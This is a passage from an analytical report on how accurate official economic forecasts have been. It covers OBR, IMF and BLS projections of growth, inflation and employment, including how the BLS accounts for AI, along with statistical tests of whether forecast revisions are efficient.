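Here φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly forecast growth returns to its old average. Suppose that average is 2%, φ is 0.5, and growth falls permanently to 0.5%. The model forecasts 1.25% for next year, about 1.6% for the year after, and almost 2% for the fifth year. Growth stays at 0.5%, so these forecasts are too high by about 0.75, 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points. Forecasts made the following year will have the same errors, and so will all later ones until someone changes the old average.

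Castle and colleagues compared the OBR's forecasts with a simple rule that projects productivity from its behaviour over the previous two years. Before the pandemic, the rule was substantially more accurate beyond about five quarters ahead. With data up to 2025, the two were about equally accurate up to ten quarters ahead, and the rule's advantage grew steadily after that. The three researchers have an interest in the result because they developed the rule, but they published it in 2022, which makes the data since then a fairer test.

 

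The OBR had difficulty telling a temporary slump from a permanent slowdown because the two look the same at first. In March 2025 it published one scenario in which productivity growth averaged 1.2% a year to 2029 and another in which it stayed at 0.3%. A JP Morgan economist told the Reuters reporter Schomberg that cutting expected annual growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points could cost the public finances £9 billion to £18 billion a year. The chancellor's margin for meeting the budget rules was then just under £10 billion.

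The OBR's forecasts for GDP as a whole have tended to be too pessimistic one year ahead and too optimistic further out. According to its July 2025 evaluation, quoted by the financial news service MNI, its forecasts since 2010 had been too low by 0.4 points on average at one year, and too high by 0.3 points at two years and 0.7 at five.

### Inflation in 2021 and 2022: a sudden shock

Inflation forecasts failed in a different way. In March 2021, the OBR forecast UK inflation of 1.7% for the financial year 2021–22. Its *Forecast evaluation report* on that year recorded 4.0%. Central banks, whose main job is to control inflation, also underestimated it. In December 2021, the European Central Bank forecast euro-area inflation of 3.2% for 2022, and the actual rate was 8.4%.

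Forecasters in early 2021 could not have been expected to include Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the jump in energy prices that followed, but inflation forecasts stayed too low even after the invasion. In March 2023, a year into the war, the OBR expected inflation of 0.6% in 2024–25, but it was 2.4%. In its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the OBR explained that it had judged the direct effect of energy prices about right but had underestimated how far they would feed into wages and other prices. It has since changed its models to allow for this.

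The two British failures call for different checks. The productivity forecasts erred in the same direction year after year, so a reader could have noticed the pattern and marked the next forecast down. The inflation forecasts before 2021 showed no such pattern. Their lesson is that the usual error, measured in calm years, greatly understated how far off a forecast could be.

### The forecasters' defence

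Forecasters reply that some shocks are impossible to predict. The OBR says its central forecast assumes no new shocks and no change in stated government policy, although it expects both shocks and policy changes. It considers its scenarios and ranges at least as important for policymakers as the central number.

Unforeseen shocks are a fair defence of the forecasters, though they can excuse too much. When the OBR evaluated its five-year forecasts for 2024–25, it focused on a scenario from July 2020 because it had completed its official March 2020 forecast before the scale of the pandemic was clear. That choice makes sense for learning how well the OBR understood the pandemic, but a government that had based its plans on the March forecast still faced the full error. A shock also excuses only the forecasts made before it, so the March 2023 inflation forecast does not have that excuse.

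Forecasters also point out that nobody else does better. Celasun and colleagues found that the IMF and Consensus Economics were about equally accurate for the current and next year, and that whichever published a few weeks later tended to be more accurate. Outside forecasters overestimated growth five years ahead by 0.6 points, almost as much as the OBR did. The OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing have typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones, according to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament.

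These comparisons are a good reason not to replace the IMF or the OBR with a bank's forecasts. They don't make the five-year forecasts any more accurate. (Similar forecasts may also partly reflect copying, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.)

### What the record implies for AI growth forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth usually look five to ten years ahead, where the record is weakest or missing. The IMF and OBR evaluations stop at five years because the forecasts do. The OBR's newest forecast, in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), ends in 2031–32. The US Congressional Budget Office's latest review (CBO, 2025) scored forecasts from as early as 1976, but also over no more than five years.

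The typical error is large compared with the effect the IMF expects from AI. Georgieva's figure was about half a percentage point a year, which would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years. If the IMF's typical error for a rich country stayed at 1.8 points in each of those years and the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel. The typical error in average growth over the decade would then be 1.8 ÷ √10, or about 0.6 points, which is still more than the AI effect. Errors that go in the same direction, as the OBR's did on productivity, cancel much less.

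The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated a roughly two-thirds chance that US GDP would grow by an average of between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is nearly five times as wide as Georgieva's half point, though it includes inflation, and the range for real growth may be narrower.

The IMF's growth forecasts three to five years ahead have also typically been half a percentage point too high, even without assuming a boost from AI. If a government adds another half point for AI and AI then contributes nothing, it could overestimate growth by a full point a year. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) found that countries with over-optimistic growth forecasts were more likely to have recessions and fiscal problems later.

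Even an accurate forecast of total growth wouldn't show that its estimate of AI's contribution was right. The OBR's July 2020 scenario came close on government borrowing in 2024–25 as a share of GDP, but only because it had underestimated both spending, by £216 billion, and revenue, by £180 billion, and the errors largely offset each other. Similarly, a forecaster could overestimate AI's contribution, underestimate immigration, and still get GDP right.

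This record doesn't show that forecasts of an AI boom are too high. Official forecasts, including the OBR's, have been too high because they assumed that growth would return to its old rate. If AI permanently raised productivity growth, the same assumption would make forecasts too low every year. Economists at Pantheon Macroeconomics made a version of this argument before the OBR's 2025 downgrade, calling it "unreasonably pessimistic" to assume near-stagnant productivity forever and pointing to AI's potential, as City AM reported in *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*.

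The past average would also miss such a change, even though it has been hard to beat at long horizons. Castle and colleagues' rule would adapt faster because it uses only the last two years, but only after the extra growth had appeared in the data.

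## How accurate official employment projections have been

Evaluations of official growth forecasts only cover forecasts up to five years ahead, but the BLS projects US employment ten years ahead and has spent decades checking its old projections against actual employment. Many users treat these projections as forecasts, so it is fair to judge them as forecasts.

### How the BLS builds a projection

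Slides by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022) show that its economists work down from the whole economy to single occupations. They begin with the labour force, meaning everyone who will have a job or be looking for one in the target year. From this they derive total employment and GDP, assuming full employment. They then estimate how much consumers, businesses, government and foreign buyers will spend on each industry's products. Industries also buy from each other (a car factory needs steel), so the economists use tables of these purchases to work out each industry's total output. They divide that output by the expected output per worker to get the number of jobs in each of about 300 industries. Finally, they adjust these job counts to add up to total employment.

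The last step divides each industry's jobs among about 800 occupations. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) notes that flight attendants made up 25.8% of workers in scheduled air transport in 2019. If the industry had 500,000 workers and the BLS expected 550,000 in ten years, keeping that share constant would raise the number of flight attendants from 129,000 to 141,900. If BLS economists expected airlines to use smaller cabin crews and lowered the share to 24%, they would project only 132,000. Most of the BLS's assumptions about AI enter the projections through changes to such shares.

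### The score for 2014–24

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, published in April 2026, found that for 2014 to 2024 the bureau correctly projected whether employment would grow or shrink in 86% of major occupational groups, such as sales or construction. That is 19 of the 22 groups. But only 4 groups shrank, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 18, or 82%.

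The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. The BLS projected 2 declines and 4 occurred, so it must have gotten an even number of groups wrong, either 2 if both projected declines occurred or 4 if only one did. But 19 right out of 22 leaves 3 wrong. The BLS may have treated a group with almost no change as a special case. Either way, it beat the simple rule by at most two groups, and possibly by none.

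The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) was less accurate about the amount of growth. It projected average growth of 6.5% over the decade, but the actual figure was 12.9%. It attributed the difference to the long recovery from the 2007–09 recession and the expansion after the pandemic. The BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports a shortfall of 9.4 million jobs outside farming and self-employment, with 149.1 million projected and 158.6 million actual. A forecast that simply repeated the previous decade's growth in total employment, which was 4.4% according to annual BLS figures, would have missed by more.

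#### Which jobs gained and which lost

For a decision about training, the total matters less than the mix of jobs. The BLS scores the mix by comparing each group's projected share of employment with its actual share, ignoring whether the difference is positive or negative, and adding up the results:

score = |projected share of group 1 − actual share of group 1| + |projected share of group 2 − actual share of group 2| + ...

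For the 22 major groups, the BLS scored 9.6 percentage points and the naive benchmark scored 11.5, where lower is better. The benchmark assumes that every group keeps its 2014 share, so its score also measures how much the mix changed. Each misplaced job counts twice, once in the group with too many jobs and once in the group with too few. The BLS therefore put about 4.8% of all jobs in the wrong group, compared with about 5.7% for the benchmark.

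Ten-year projections by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had about a sixth less error than a benchmark that assumed nothing would change. For detailed occupations, the BLS's error score was 19.6, only about 7% lower than the benchmark's 21.1. The BLS was more accurate than the benchmark for 475 occupations and less accurate for 345.

The average hides large differences between groups. The table shows the eight whose share of employment changed most.

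| Occupational group | Actual change in share (points) | BLS error (points) | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 2.11 | 2.17 | none |
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 | 30% |
| Sales | 1.69 | 1.55 | 8% |
| Business and financial operations | 1.22 | 1.13 | 7% |
| Production | 0.84 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.62 | 0.45 | 27% |
| Personal care and service | 0.62 | 0.37 | 40% |
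| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.55 | 0.04 | 93% |

Healthcare practitioners, production workers and office staff account for almost nine-tenths of the BLS's advantage. All three groups were continuing old trends. Atalay's figures show that factory and office jobs had been losing share since at least 2000, and an ageing population needs more healthcare. The BLS's projections were of almost no use in predicting the growth or decline of management, sales and business jobs, although together these shifted by more than the other five groups in the table combined.

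The BLS recommends focusing on the direction and relative size of the changes in its 2025–35 projections, not the exact values. That is sensible advice, but direction is easy to get right when nearly everything grows, and past projections of relative size have been only a little better than guesswork outside a few long-running trends.

The industry scores have a similar weakness. The BLS correctly projected whether employment would grow or shrink in 11 of 16 major sectors (69%). It expected utilities, information, manufacturing and the federal government to shrink, but all four grew. It expected mining to grow slightly, but mining shrank. Predicting growth everywhere would have avoided four of these five mistakes. The BLS beat its own benchmark in most sectors, but that benchmark was easy to beat. For example, it put construction at 3.5 million jobs when the outcome was 8.2 million.

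### Earlier decades

In the evaluation of the 2008–18 projections, the errors in growth were in the opposite direction, but the improvement on the naive benchmark was almost the same.

| | 2008–18 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth projected | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| Average actual growth | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Score for major groups, BLS and benchmark | 8.1 and 9.4 | 9.6 and 11.5 |
| Error removed, major groups | 14% | 17% |
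| Score for detailed occupations, BLS and benchmark | 14.7 and 15.8 | 19.6 and 21.1 |
| Error removed, detailed occupations | 7% | 7% |

The BLS's errors in projecting total growth ran in opposite directions in the two decades, so they don't show a consistent bias. The results do suggest that the BLS has some skill at projecting the mix of jobs, because it beat the benchmark on every measure in the table, but that this skill is small.

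The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that its 2008–18 projections correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow or shrink 78% of the time, but which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole only 52% of the time. If about half of occupations outgrow the economy, random guessing would do nearly as well on the second question. The 78% is for individual occupations, so comparing it with the 86% for major groups doesn't show that the BLS improved.

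Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used a different method and reached a more favorable conclusion. He compared projected with actual changes in occupations' shares of the workforce and found that BLS projections from 2010 explained 25.6% of the variation up to 2019, compared with 16.3% for the 2000s. If growth rates follow a bell curve, the 2010s result implies that the projections put about two-thirds of occupations on the correct side of the average. Atalay used broader groups of occupations, whose random ups and downs partly cancel, which may explain some of the difference from 52%.

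He then tested whether the BLS could have done better. Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, the source of the famous 47%, explained 18.5% of the variation on their own. Adding them to the BLS projections explained 8.3% more than the projections did alone. Frey and Osborne published in 2013, when part of the decade was already over, which may have helped them a little. Still, the result suggests that the BLS underused what was then known about automation.

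Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, compared the BLS's projections of gradual change with the idea of mass job loss, using employment data for 2010 to 2023. The data strongly favoured gradual change. Automation scores helped to identify which occupations would do relatively badly, but the popular reading of the 47% as a count of lost jobs was far more wrong than the BLS's projections. Handel's data stop a year after the release of ChatGPT, which is too early to settle the question for generative AI.

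Older reviews suggest that more elaborate methods didn't help much. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, judged that the BLS had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. Rosenthal ran the BLS office that made the projections, which makes the finding of no improvement more believable than the finding of accuracy. Bishop and Carter, at Cornell University, were more critical. They called the BLS's earlier projections, which simply extended past changes in occupations' shares, "remarkably accurate", but found that after the BLS changed its methods in the early 1980s, it projected too little growth in professional and managerial jobs and too much in low-skilled ones. Management was again the largest miss in 2014–24.

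### When technology changes a job

The BLS did see some technological changes coming. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, by three BLS economists (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025), gives the example of photographic process workers, who develop and print film. There were 86,300 of them in 2004, and past data showed no decline. Digital cameras were already replacing film, so the BLS overrode its models and projected a fall of 23.6% by 2014. Employment fell by 67%, to 28,800, which was about three times the projected loss.

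Official forecasters made no adjustment for truck drivers, despite widespread predictions of self-driving trucks in the 2010s, because they expected regulation and safety concerns to delay the technology. The number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023, so cutting driver training because of those predictions would have been a mistake.

The two cases show that by waiting for clear evidence before it adjusts a projection, the BLS avoids false alarms about technologies that arrive late but greatly underestimates the effect of those that take over quickly. Sometimes it also gets the direction of change wrong. According to Atalay, the BLS projected in 2010 that the number of telemarketers would grow 7% over the next decade, but it fell by almost half.

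Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found the same pattern more widely. He found that the BLS often gets the direction right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. His most striking example is data scientists, whose number grew by 553% against a projected 23%. The BLS counted 245,900 data scientists in 2024, so that growth would imply fewer than 40,000 at the start, which is plausible for such a new job. But the US job classification had no separate category for data scientists until its 2018 revision, so some of the growth may come from reclassifying existing workers.

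Heppner's other example, retail sales, involves many more people. He found that the BLS expected employment to stay stable, but it began to fall after 2014. The BLS's industry scores show a small miss in the number of retail jobs, with 15.5 million in 2024 instead of the projected 16.1 million. The miss was larger as a share of all jobs, at 9.8% instead of 10.8%, because the economy as a whole had far more jobs than projected.

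Many of the missing jobs probably moved to warehousing and delivery for online shopping. Transport and warehousing had 6.7 million jobs in 2024, compared with the 4.8 million the BLS had projected, and its share of employment was a full percentage point higher than projected. A state that had planned its training courses by these projections would have prepared too many people for shop work and too few for logistics, and even an accurate forecast of total employment would not have revealed the problem.

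### The AI case studies

Machovec and colleagues explained how the BLS applied the same caution to AI in its 2023–33 projections, using what it knew in June 2024. For each occupation, its economists asked which tasks AI could speed up and whether lower costs would raise demand enough to keep people employed.

The economists expected employment of software developers to grow by 17.9%, against 4.0% for all occupations. AI can write and test code, so a given program needs fewer developers. But cheaper software may lead customers to want more of it, and companies need developers to build AI systems. The economists accepted that the first effect could be stronger, but saw no clear evidence that it would be.

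Among legal jobs, they expected AI to affect paralegals most, because it can search and summarise documents. They projected growth of 1.2% for paralegals and 5.2% for lawyers, who would still have to check the software's output for errors. They projected a 4.4% fall for claims adjusters, who assess damage for insurers, because drones can photograph a damaged roof and AI can estimate the payout. They projected 17.1% growth for personal financial advisers, even though automated services already compete with them. Older people have more savings and more complicated finances, and in one 2023 survey only 5.9% of these services' users were 60 or older.

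These arguments are reasonable, but most depend on how quickly demand grows or customers change their habits, and neither past data nor the technology is enough to determine that. The evidence on financial advisers is also likely to become outdated quickly, because people who use automated advice in their forties may still use it in their sixties.

By August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had made further adjustments to its projections, mostly for computer, arts, legal and business administration jobs, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. It still adjusts conservatively, only where it finds the evidence convincing.

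### The 18 flagged occupations

In November 2024 the BLS named 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as likely to be affected by AI. In an early test of that forecast, employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026).

The average depends heavily on one occupation, medical secretaries. Employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6%, for the second year in a row, according to the full article in the Daily Herald. It can make sense to exclude medical secretaries when looking for signs of AI, because the healthcare boom could hide its effect on them. But a test of the BLS's projections should include them, because its economists expected AI to make them more productive and still projected that their employment would grow with demand for healthcare.

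The largest loss was among customer service representatives, whose number fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in one year. The BLS had projected a fall of 5.0% over the decade 2023–33. The steepest falls since May 2022, the last count before ChatGPT, were among credit authorisers and clerks (26.2%), radio and television announcers (20.8%) and sales engineers (13.2%).

None of this proves that AI caused the losses. The BLS chose occupations that it expected to suffer, and some of them, such as secretaries, had been in decline for years. A better test would compare each occupation with its own trend before 2022. The figures are better evidence about the BLS's projections than about AI. Its choice of occupations has held up reasonably well so far, but at least one of its projected declines looks far too slow.

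### Three vintages compared

The BLS publishes new employment projections every year, moving both the starting year and the target year forward by one. Because the target years are only a year apart, the change from one set of projections to the next is close to a revision, though not strictly one.

| Projected change over ten years | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +4.0% | +3.1% | +3.5% |
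| Software developers | +17.9% | +15.8% | +10.2% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | −5.5% | −5.3% |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4% | −5.1% | −5.5% |

The outlook has changed most clearly for software developers. Their expected job gain fell from about 304,000 to about 175,000 in two years. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which republishes BLS data, gives the later figure. The BLS still expects developers to do much better than the average worker, so the policy message has weakened but not reversed.

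The percentages are misleading because they make the outlook for customer service representatives seem almost unchanged. The next table draws on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* to compare what the agency projected for 2034 with what it counted only a year into the decade.

| Thousands of jobs | Count for 2024 | Projected for 2034 | Count for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
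| Customer service representatives | 2,814 | 2,660 | 2,666 |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,944 | 1,913 | 1,890 |
| Claims adjusters | 356 | 338 | 376 |

Employment of customer service representatives fell in one year by 96% of the decline projected for ten years. Employment of secretaries fell by much more than its projected ten-year decline. So had employment of computer programmers, who write code to other people's designs and whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts separately from developers. The 2023–33 projections had their number falling from 139,400 to 126,000, according to O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*. In the next set of projections, the BLS's *Computer Programmers* put their number in 2024 at 121,200.

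Employment of claims adjusters is a reason not to conclude that AI is simply ahead of schedule. The BLS has projected a decline in every edition of its projections, but their number has grown every year. It now expects about 355,000 in 2035, more than the 345,000 there were in 2023.

Even a correct projection of decline can mislead a government planning training places. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projects 141,800 fewer customer service representative jobs by 2035, but also 289,500 openings every year, because so many people leave the occupation or retire. Cutting training courses in proportion to the projected decline would do less harm than closing them.

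### Payroll revisions and the starting point

A projection also depends on the starting number of jobs, which the BLS keeps correcting. It estimates employment every month from a survey of employers, then corrects the estimates once a year using tax records that cover almost all employers. AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed* reported that the economist Mark Zandi expected the 2025 correction to show that job growth had been overstated. In September 2025, the BLS estimated that there had been about 900,000 fewer jobs that March than it had thought, and its final figure in February 2026 was about the same.

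That is about 0.6% of all payroll jobs, but roughly a sixth of the 5.2 million jobs that the BLS expected the economy to add between 2024 and 2034. The BLS published that projection in August 2025, before the correction.

A lower starting point can make the outlook seem better. The BLS derives total employment in the final year from its labour force projection, so if it finds fewer jobs at the start and leaves that projection alone, projected growth goes up. Something like this happened between the last two sets of projections. If the 2024–34 path had continued for another year, it would have gone from 170.5 million jobs in 2025 to 175.7 million in 2035. The new projections start 0.2 million lower and end 0.5 million higher. A little under a third of the improvement in projected growth therefore came from the lower start, which may reflect weak hiring in 2025 as well as the corrected data.

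For single occupations, the starting count can matter more than the projected change. The payroll correction was far too small to explain a 5% fall in customer service jobs, but the BLS bases its occupational counts on a separate survey, which also has errors. If the count for 2024 was too high, part of the fall never happened. Either way, the projected ten-year change stayed near −5% while the number of jobs expected in the mid-2030s fell from 2.66 million to 2.52 million. Comparisons between different years' projections should therefore include the projected number of jobs as well as the percentage change.

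## Testing whether revisions reflect new information

The BLS lowered its projected growth for software developers two years in a row. Its economists may have received new evidence of weaker growth each time, or they may have had the evidence from the start and incorporated it gradually, in which case users should expect another cut. Economists have tests to distinguish these explanations, but the tests require far more than two revisions.

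A good forecaster revises a forecast when they learn something relevant, but the next revision should be unpredictable. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2.0% for next year while privately expecting to cut that to 1.5% in the autumn. The economist's best estimate is already 1.5%, and a reader who foresees the cut can improve on the published forecast by using 1.5% now.

A forecast is efficient if nobody could have predicted its errors or later revisions from information available at the time. An efficient forecast can still be inaccurate, as when an oil price forecast has huge errors that nobody could have predicted.

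### Three conditions for an efficient forecast

F₁ is the earlier forecast, F₂ is the later forecast of the same quantity for the same date, and y is the outcome. The revision is R = F₂ − F₁, and the errors are e₁ = F₁ − y and e₂ = F₂ − y.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero expected revision | E[R] = 0, given what the forecaster knew at F₁ | On average, upward and downward revisions cancel |
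| No correlation between successive revisions | Cov(R₁, R₂) = 0 | A cut this spring is no guide to the revision in the autumn |
| Error variances add up | Var(e₁) = Var(e₂) + Var(R) | The forecast moves exactly as much as the gain in accuracy justifies |

The third condition follows from e₁ = e₂ − R. In an efficient forecast, the revision R is uncorrelated with the remaining error e₂, since otherwise a reader could use R to predict e₂. The variance of e₁ is therefore the sum of the variances of e₂ and R.

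Revisions can meet the first condition even if upgrades outnumber downgrades. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a recession, in which case the forecaster cuts its forecast by 3 points, and otherwise it raises the forecast by a third of a point. Nine in ten revisions would be upgrades, but the average revision would be zero. A run of small upgrades is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, especially in a period without a recession.

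### How much an IMF forecast should move

The third condition gives the normal size of a revision. In the record that Celasun and colleagues compiled, the IMF's RMSE for a typical advanced economy was 1.8 points in April of the year before and 0.7 points in October of the year itself, eighteen months later. The typical revision between those dates should then be:

√(1.8² − 0.7²) = √(3.24 − 0.49) = √2.75 ≈ 1.7 points

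Large revisions within eighteen months are therefore normal. If revisions follow a bell curve, a forecast has about an 11% chance of being cut by more than 2 percentage points, and one that starts at 1% growth has about a 27% chance of turning negative.

These percentages are rough. The calculation treats the RMSE as a standard deviation, which ignores bias, though the bias at these two horizons is tiny. It subtracts one median from another, so the result may not match any actual country. It also assumes that the IMF's forecasts are efficient. The assumption of a bell curve probably matters most. Real economies have more extreme years than a bell curve predicts, and the RMSEs leave out 2009, so the true chance of a very large cut is higher.

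The same formula gives a very different result for longer horizons. The IMF's typical error for advanced economies is about the same five years ahead as one year ahead, so an efficient forecaster would hardly revise at all between those two points. When the IMF revises its forecast of a rich country's growth three years ahead, most of the change is probably noise.

### Three tests

William Nordhaus proposed the simplest test in 1987, which is to measure whether each revision of a forecast for a given target date is correlated with the revision before it. A positive correlation means smoothing, where the forecaster adjusts only partly to new information and later revises again in the same direction. If the correlation is negative, revisions tend to undo each other, as they would if the forecaster had gone too far the first time.

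The Nordhaus test is useful for AI forecasts because it doesn't use the outcome. If an institution forecast 2030 productivity growth every year from 2024, its revisions could be tested well before 2030. The test needs forecasts of the same quantity for the same target date, so it can't be applied to the World Economic Forum's reversal.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko's test, from 2015, does use the outcome. It asks whether revisions predict the errors that remain after them:

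y − F₂ = a + b × (F₂ − F₁)

The left side is the outcome minus the later forecast. The constant a captures any general bias. If b is zero, the forecaster revised by the right amount. If b is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecaster underreacted. If b is negative, the forecaster overreacted. For example, if b = −0.4 and we set a aside, a 1-point upgrade leaves the new forecast 0.4 points too high on average.

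Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for probabilities in 2021 that compares how much a forecaster's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. If a forecaster handles evidence correctly, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average.

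Suppose an economist puts the chance that unemployment will exceed 6% in 2028 at 30%, raises it to 70% after a bad jobs report, and later returns to 30%:

movement = 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32

fall in uncertainty = (0.3 × 0.7) − (0.3 × 0.7) = 0

The economist revised their beliefs a lot and ended up exactly as uncertain as before. One such case is only weak evidence of overreaction, because the jobs report may have given good reason for alarm and the statistical agency may then have corrected it.

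But an efficient forecaster's estimates can swing from 30% to 70% and back in only a limited share of cases. If the economist's 70% forecasts are right, the event happens in 70% of the cases that reach 70%. Since it happens in only 30% of all cases, at most 30 ÷ 70, or 43%, can ever reach 70%. By the same reasoning, at most 43% of those can fall back to 30%, so the full swing should happen in at most about 18% of cases. If an economist had forecast a hundred unrelated events, each starting at 30%, and fifty of the forecasts had swung this way, bad luck would be a very poor explanation.

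### What the tests find for the IMF

The IMF's longer-range forecasts fail the first condition. They are biased upward, and the October forecasts for the current year are biased slightly downward, which implies that the average forecast fell by about 0.6 points in between. In *Patterns in IMF Growth Forecast Revisions*, Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues (2021) found the same tendency in forecasts for 194 economies from 1990 to 2019. Revisions were larger, more volatile and more negative as the target year approached. They suggested that either the IMF's teams were too optimistic or the shocks of those years were mostly bad. Bad luck alone is a doubtful explanation over three decades, though the averages include the collapse of Eastern European economies in the early 1990s and the 2009 crisis.

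Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues also ran a version of Nordhaus's test, using revisions from one autumn to the next. Several years before the target year, successive revisions were negatively correlated, so economists who had cut a forecast one year were more likely to raise it the next. This is consistent with early revisions being mostly noise. Close to the target year, one cut tended to follow another in forecasts for advanced economies, Latin America and the Middle East. Both patterns break the second condition, and the researchers concluded that the IMF had room to improve.

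Their abstract seems more favourable, because it reports that revisions are "not autocorrelated" across vintages. That result comes from comparing revisions for different target years, such as this year's change to the 2026 forecast with last year's change to the 2025 forecast. It suggests that the IMF's teams don't repeat a revision every year, but it doesn't show that they revise any one forecast efficiently.

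They also found that revisions went in the right direction on average, so forecasts that were too high tended to come down. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any forecaster who learns something as the date approaches will pass this test, even one who corrects only a quarter of the error or overshoots somewhat.

#### Overreaction to good news

Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, applied Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test to IMF forecasts published between 1990 and January 2024. The forecasts covered 188 countries and 13 measures, including growth, inflation, unemployment and trade. The coefficient b was −0.32 for forecasts of the next year, −0.29 for two years ahead and −0.27 for three, which means the IMF's economists overreacted to news on average.

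They then separated good news from bad for nine of the measures, counting lower inflation and lower unemployment as good. The table gives b for each, with and without revisions of more than 10 percentage points.

| Year forecast | Good news | Bad news | Good news, without extremes | Bad news, without extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | −0.41 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Two years ahead | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
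| Three years ahead | −0.49 | −0.05 | −0.45 | +0.01 |

Extreme revisions make up about 2% of the sample but account for most of the overreaction to bad news. Without them, the IMF's downgrades were close to the right size, while nearly half of a typical upgrade did not come true.

Aktuğ and Rezghi attribute the difference to attention, arguing that forecasters take more care in bad times because they risk more by being wrong. In support of this, they found less overreaction during downturns and in countries borrowing from the IMF. Random error may also explain some of the overreaction. If a team's forecast is too high by accident, the error raises the revision and lowers y − F₂ by the same amount, which pushes b below zero even if nobody misjudged any news. This hardly matters to a reader of the forecast, who has reason to discount an accidental upgrade too.

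The results average over very different cases. For inflation and unemployment, Aktuğ and Rezghi found no overall overreaction three years ahead, and in advanced economies revisions at that horizon predicted errors only when they looked at upgrades separately. The regressions also explained less than a tenth of the variation in errors. Correcting for overreaction will therefore help over many forecasts, but most of the error in any single forecast will remain.

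### Smoothing and overreaction need opposite corrections

A reader who knows b, and leaves general bias aside, can correct a forecast directly:

corrected forecast = F₂ + b × (F₂ − F₁)

Suppose the IMF raises its forecast of a country's growth from 2% to 3%. If its economists overreact to new information, with b = −0.4, the corrected forecast is 2.6%. If they smooth their revisions, with b = +0.4, it is 3.4%, because the upgrade reflects only part of the new information. A reader who applies the wrong correction will be 0.8 points from the right forecast, twice the error from leaving the IMF's forecast alone.

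The sign of b depends on whether the forecast is an average or an individual's. According to Aktuğ and Rezghi, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found underreaction in the average forecasts of US professional forecasters, while later researchers found overreaction among the individual forecasters in the same survey. Both can be true because each forecaster may overreact to private information that most of the others haven't seen, so the average moves too little. The IMF's forecasts behave more like an individual's because a small team of economists produces each country's numbers.

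Even the IMF evidence conflicts on next year's growth in advanced economies. Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues found smoothing close to the target year, while Aktuğ and Rezghi found overreaction in all country groups, particularly at short horizons. The IMF's October forecast for the current year is close to the outcome, so the two tests measure nearly the same thing. The results may differ because one team studied only growth and the other pooled thirteen series. Until someone settles this, the safest choice is to leave forecasts of a rich country's growth next year uncorrected. The case for discounting upgrades is stronger for emerging economies and at longer horizons.

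### World growth forecasts from January 2025 to October 2026

The IMF publishes its world growth forecast four times a year. Between January 2025 and October 2026, its economists had to deal with a trade war, a war in the Middle East and an AI investment boom. The table shows each forecast in per cent. The 2025 figures published from January 2026 onwards are estimates for a year that had already ended.

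| Published | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Main causes the IMF gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.3 | 3.3 | | |
| April 2025 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | US tariffs |
| July 2025 | 3.0 | 3.1 | | Tariffs lower than first announced |
| October 2025 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 | Trade deals, with tariffs still a drag |
| January 2026 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | Technology investment offsetting tariffs |
| April 2026 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 | War in the Middle East |
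| July 2026 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | War, partly offset by demand for AI hardware |
| October 2026 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 | AI investment, with war still a drag |

New information could explain the five upgrades in a row that followed the large cut in the 2025 column, although the run looks like a failure of Nordhaus's test. Two of the upgrades followed deals that lowered tariffs, and the other three came after the year had ended, when the IMF was taking in new data on what had already happened. The 2026 column has no clear pattern, and seven revisions rounded to a tenth of a point are far too few for a test anyway.

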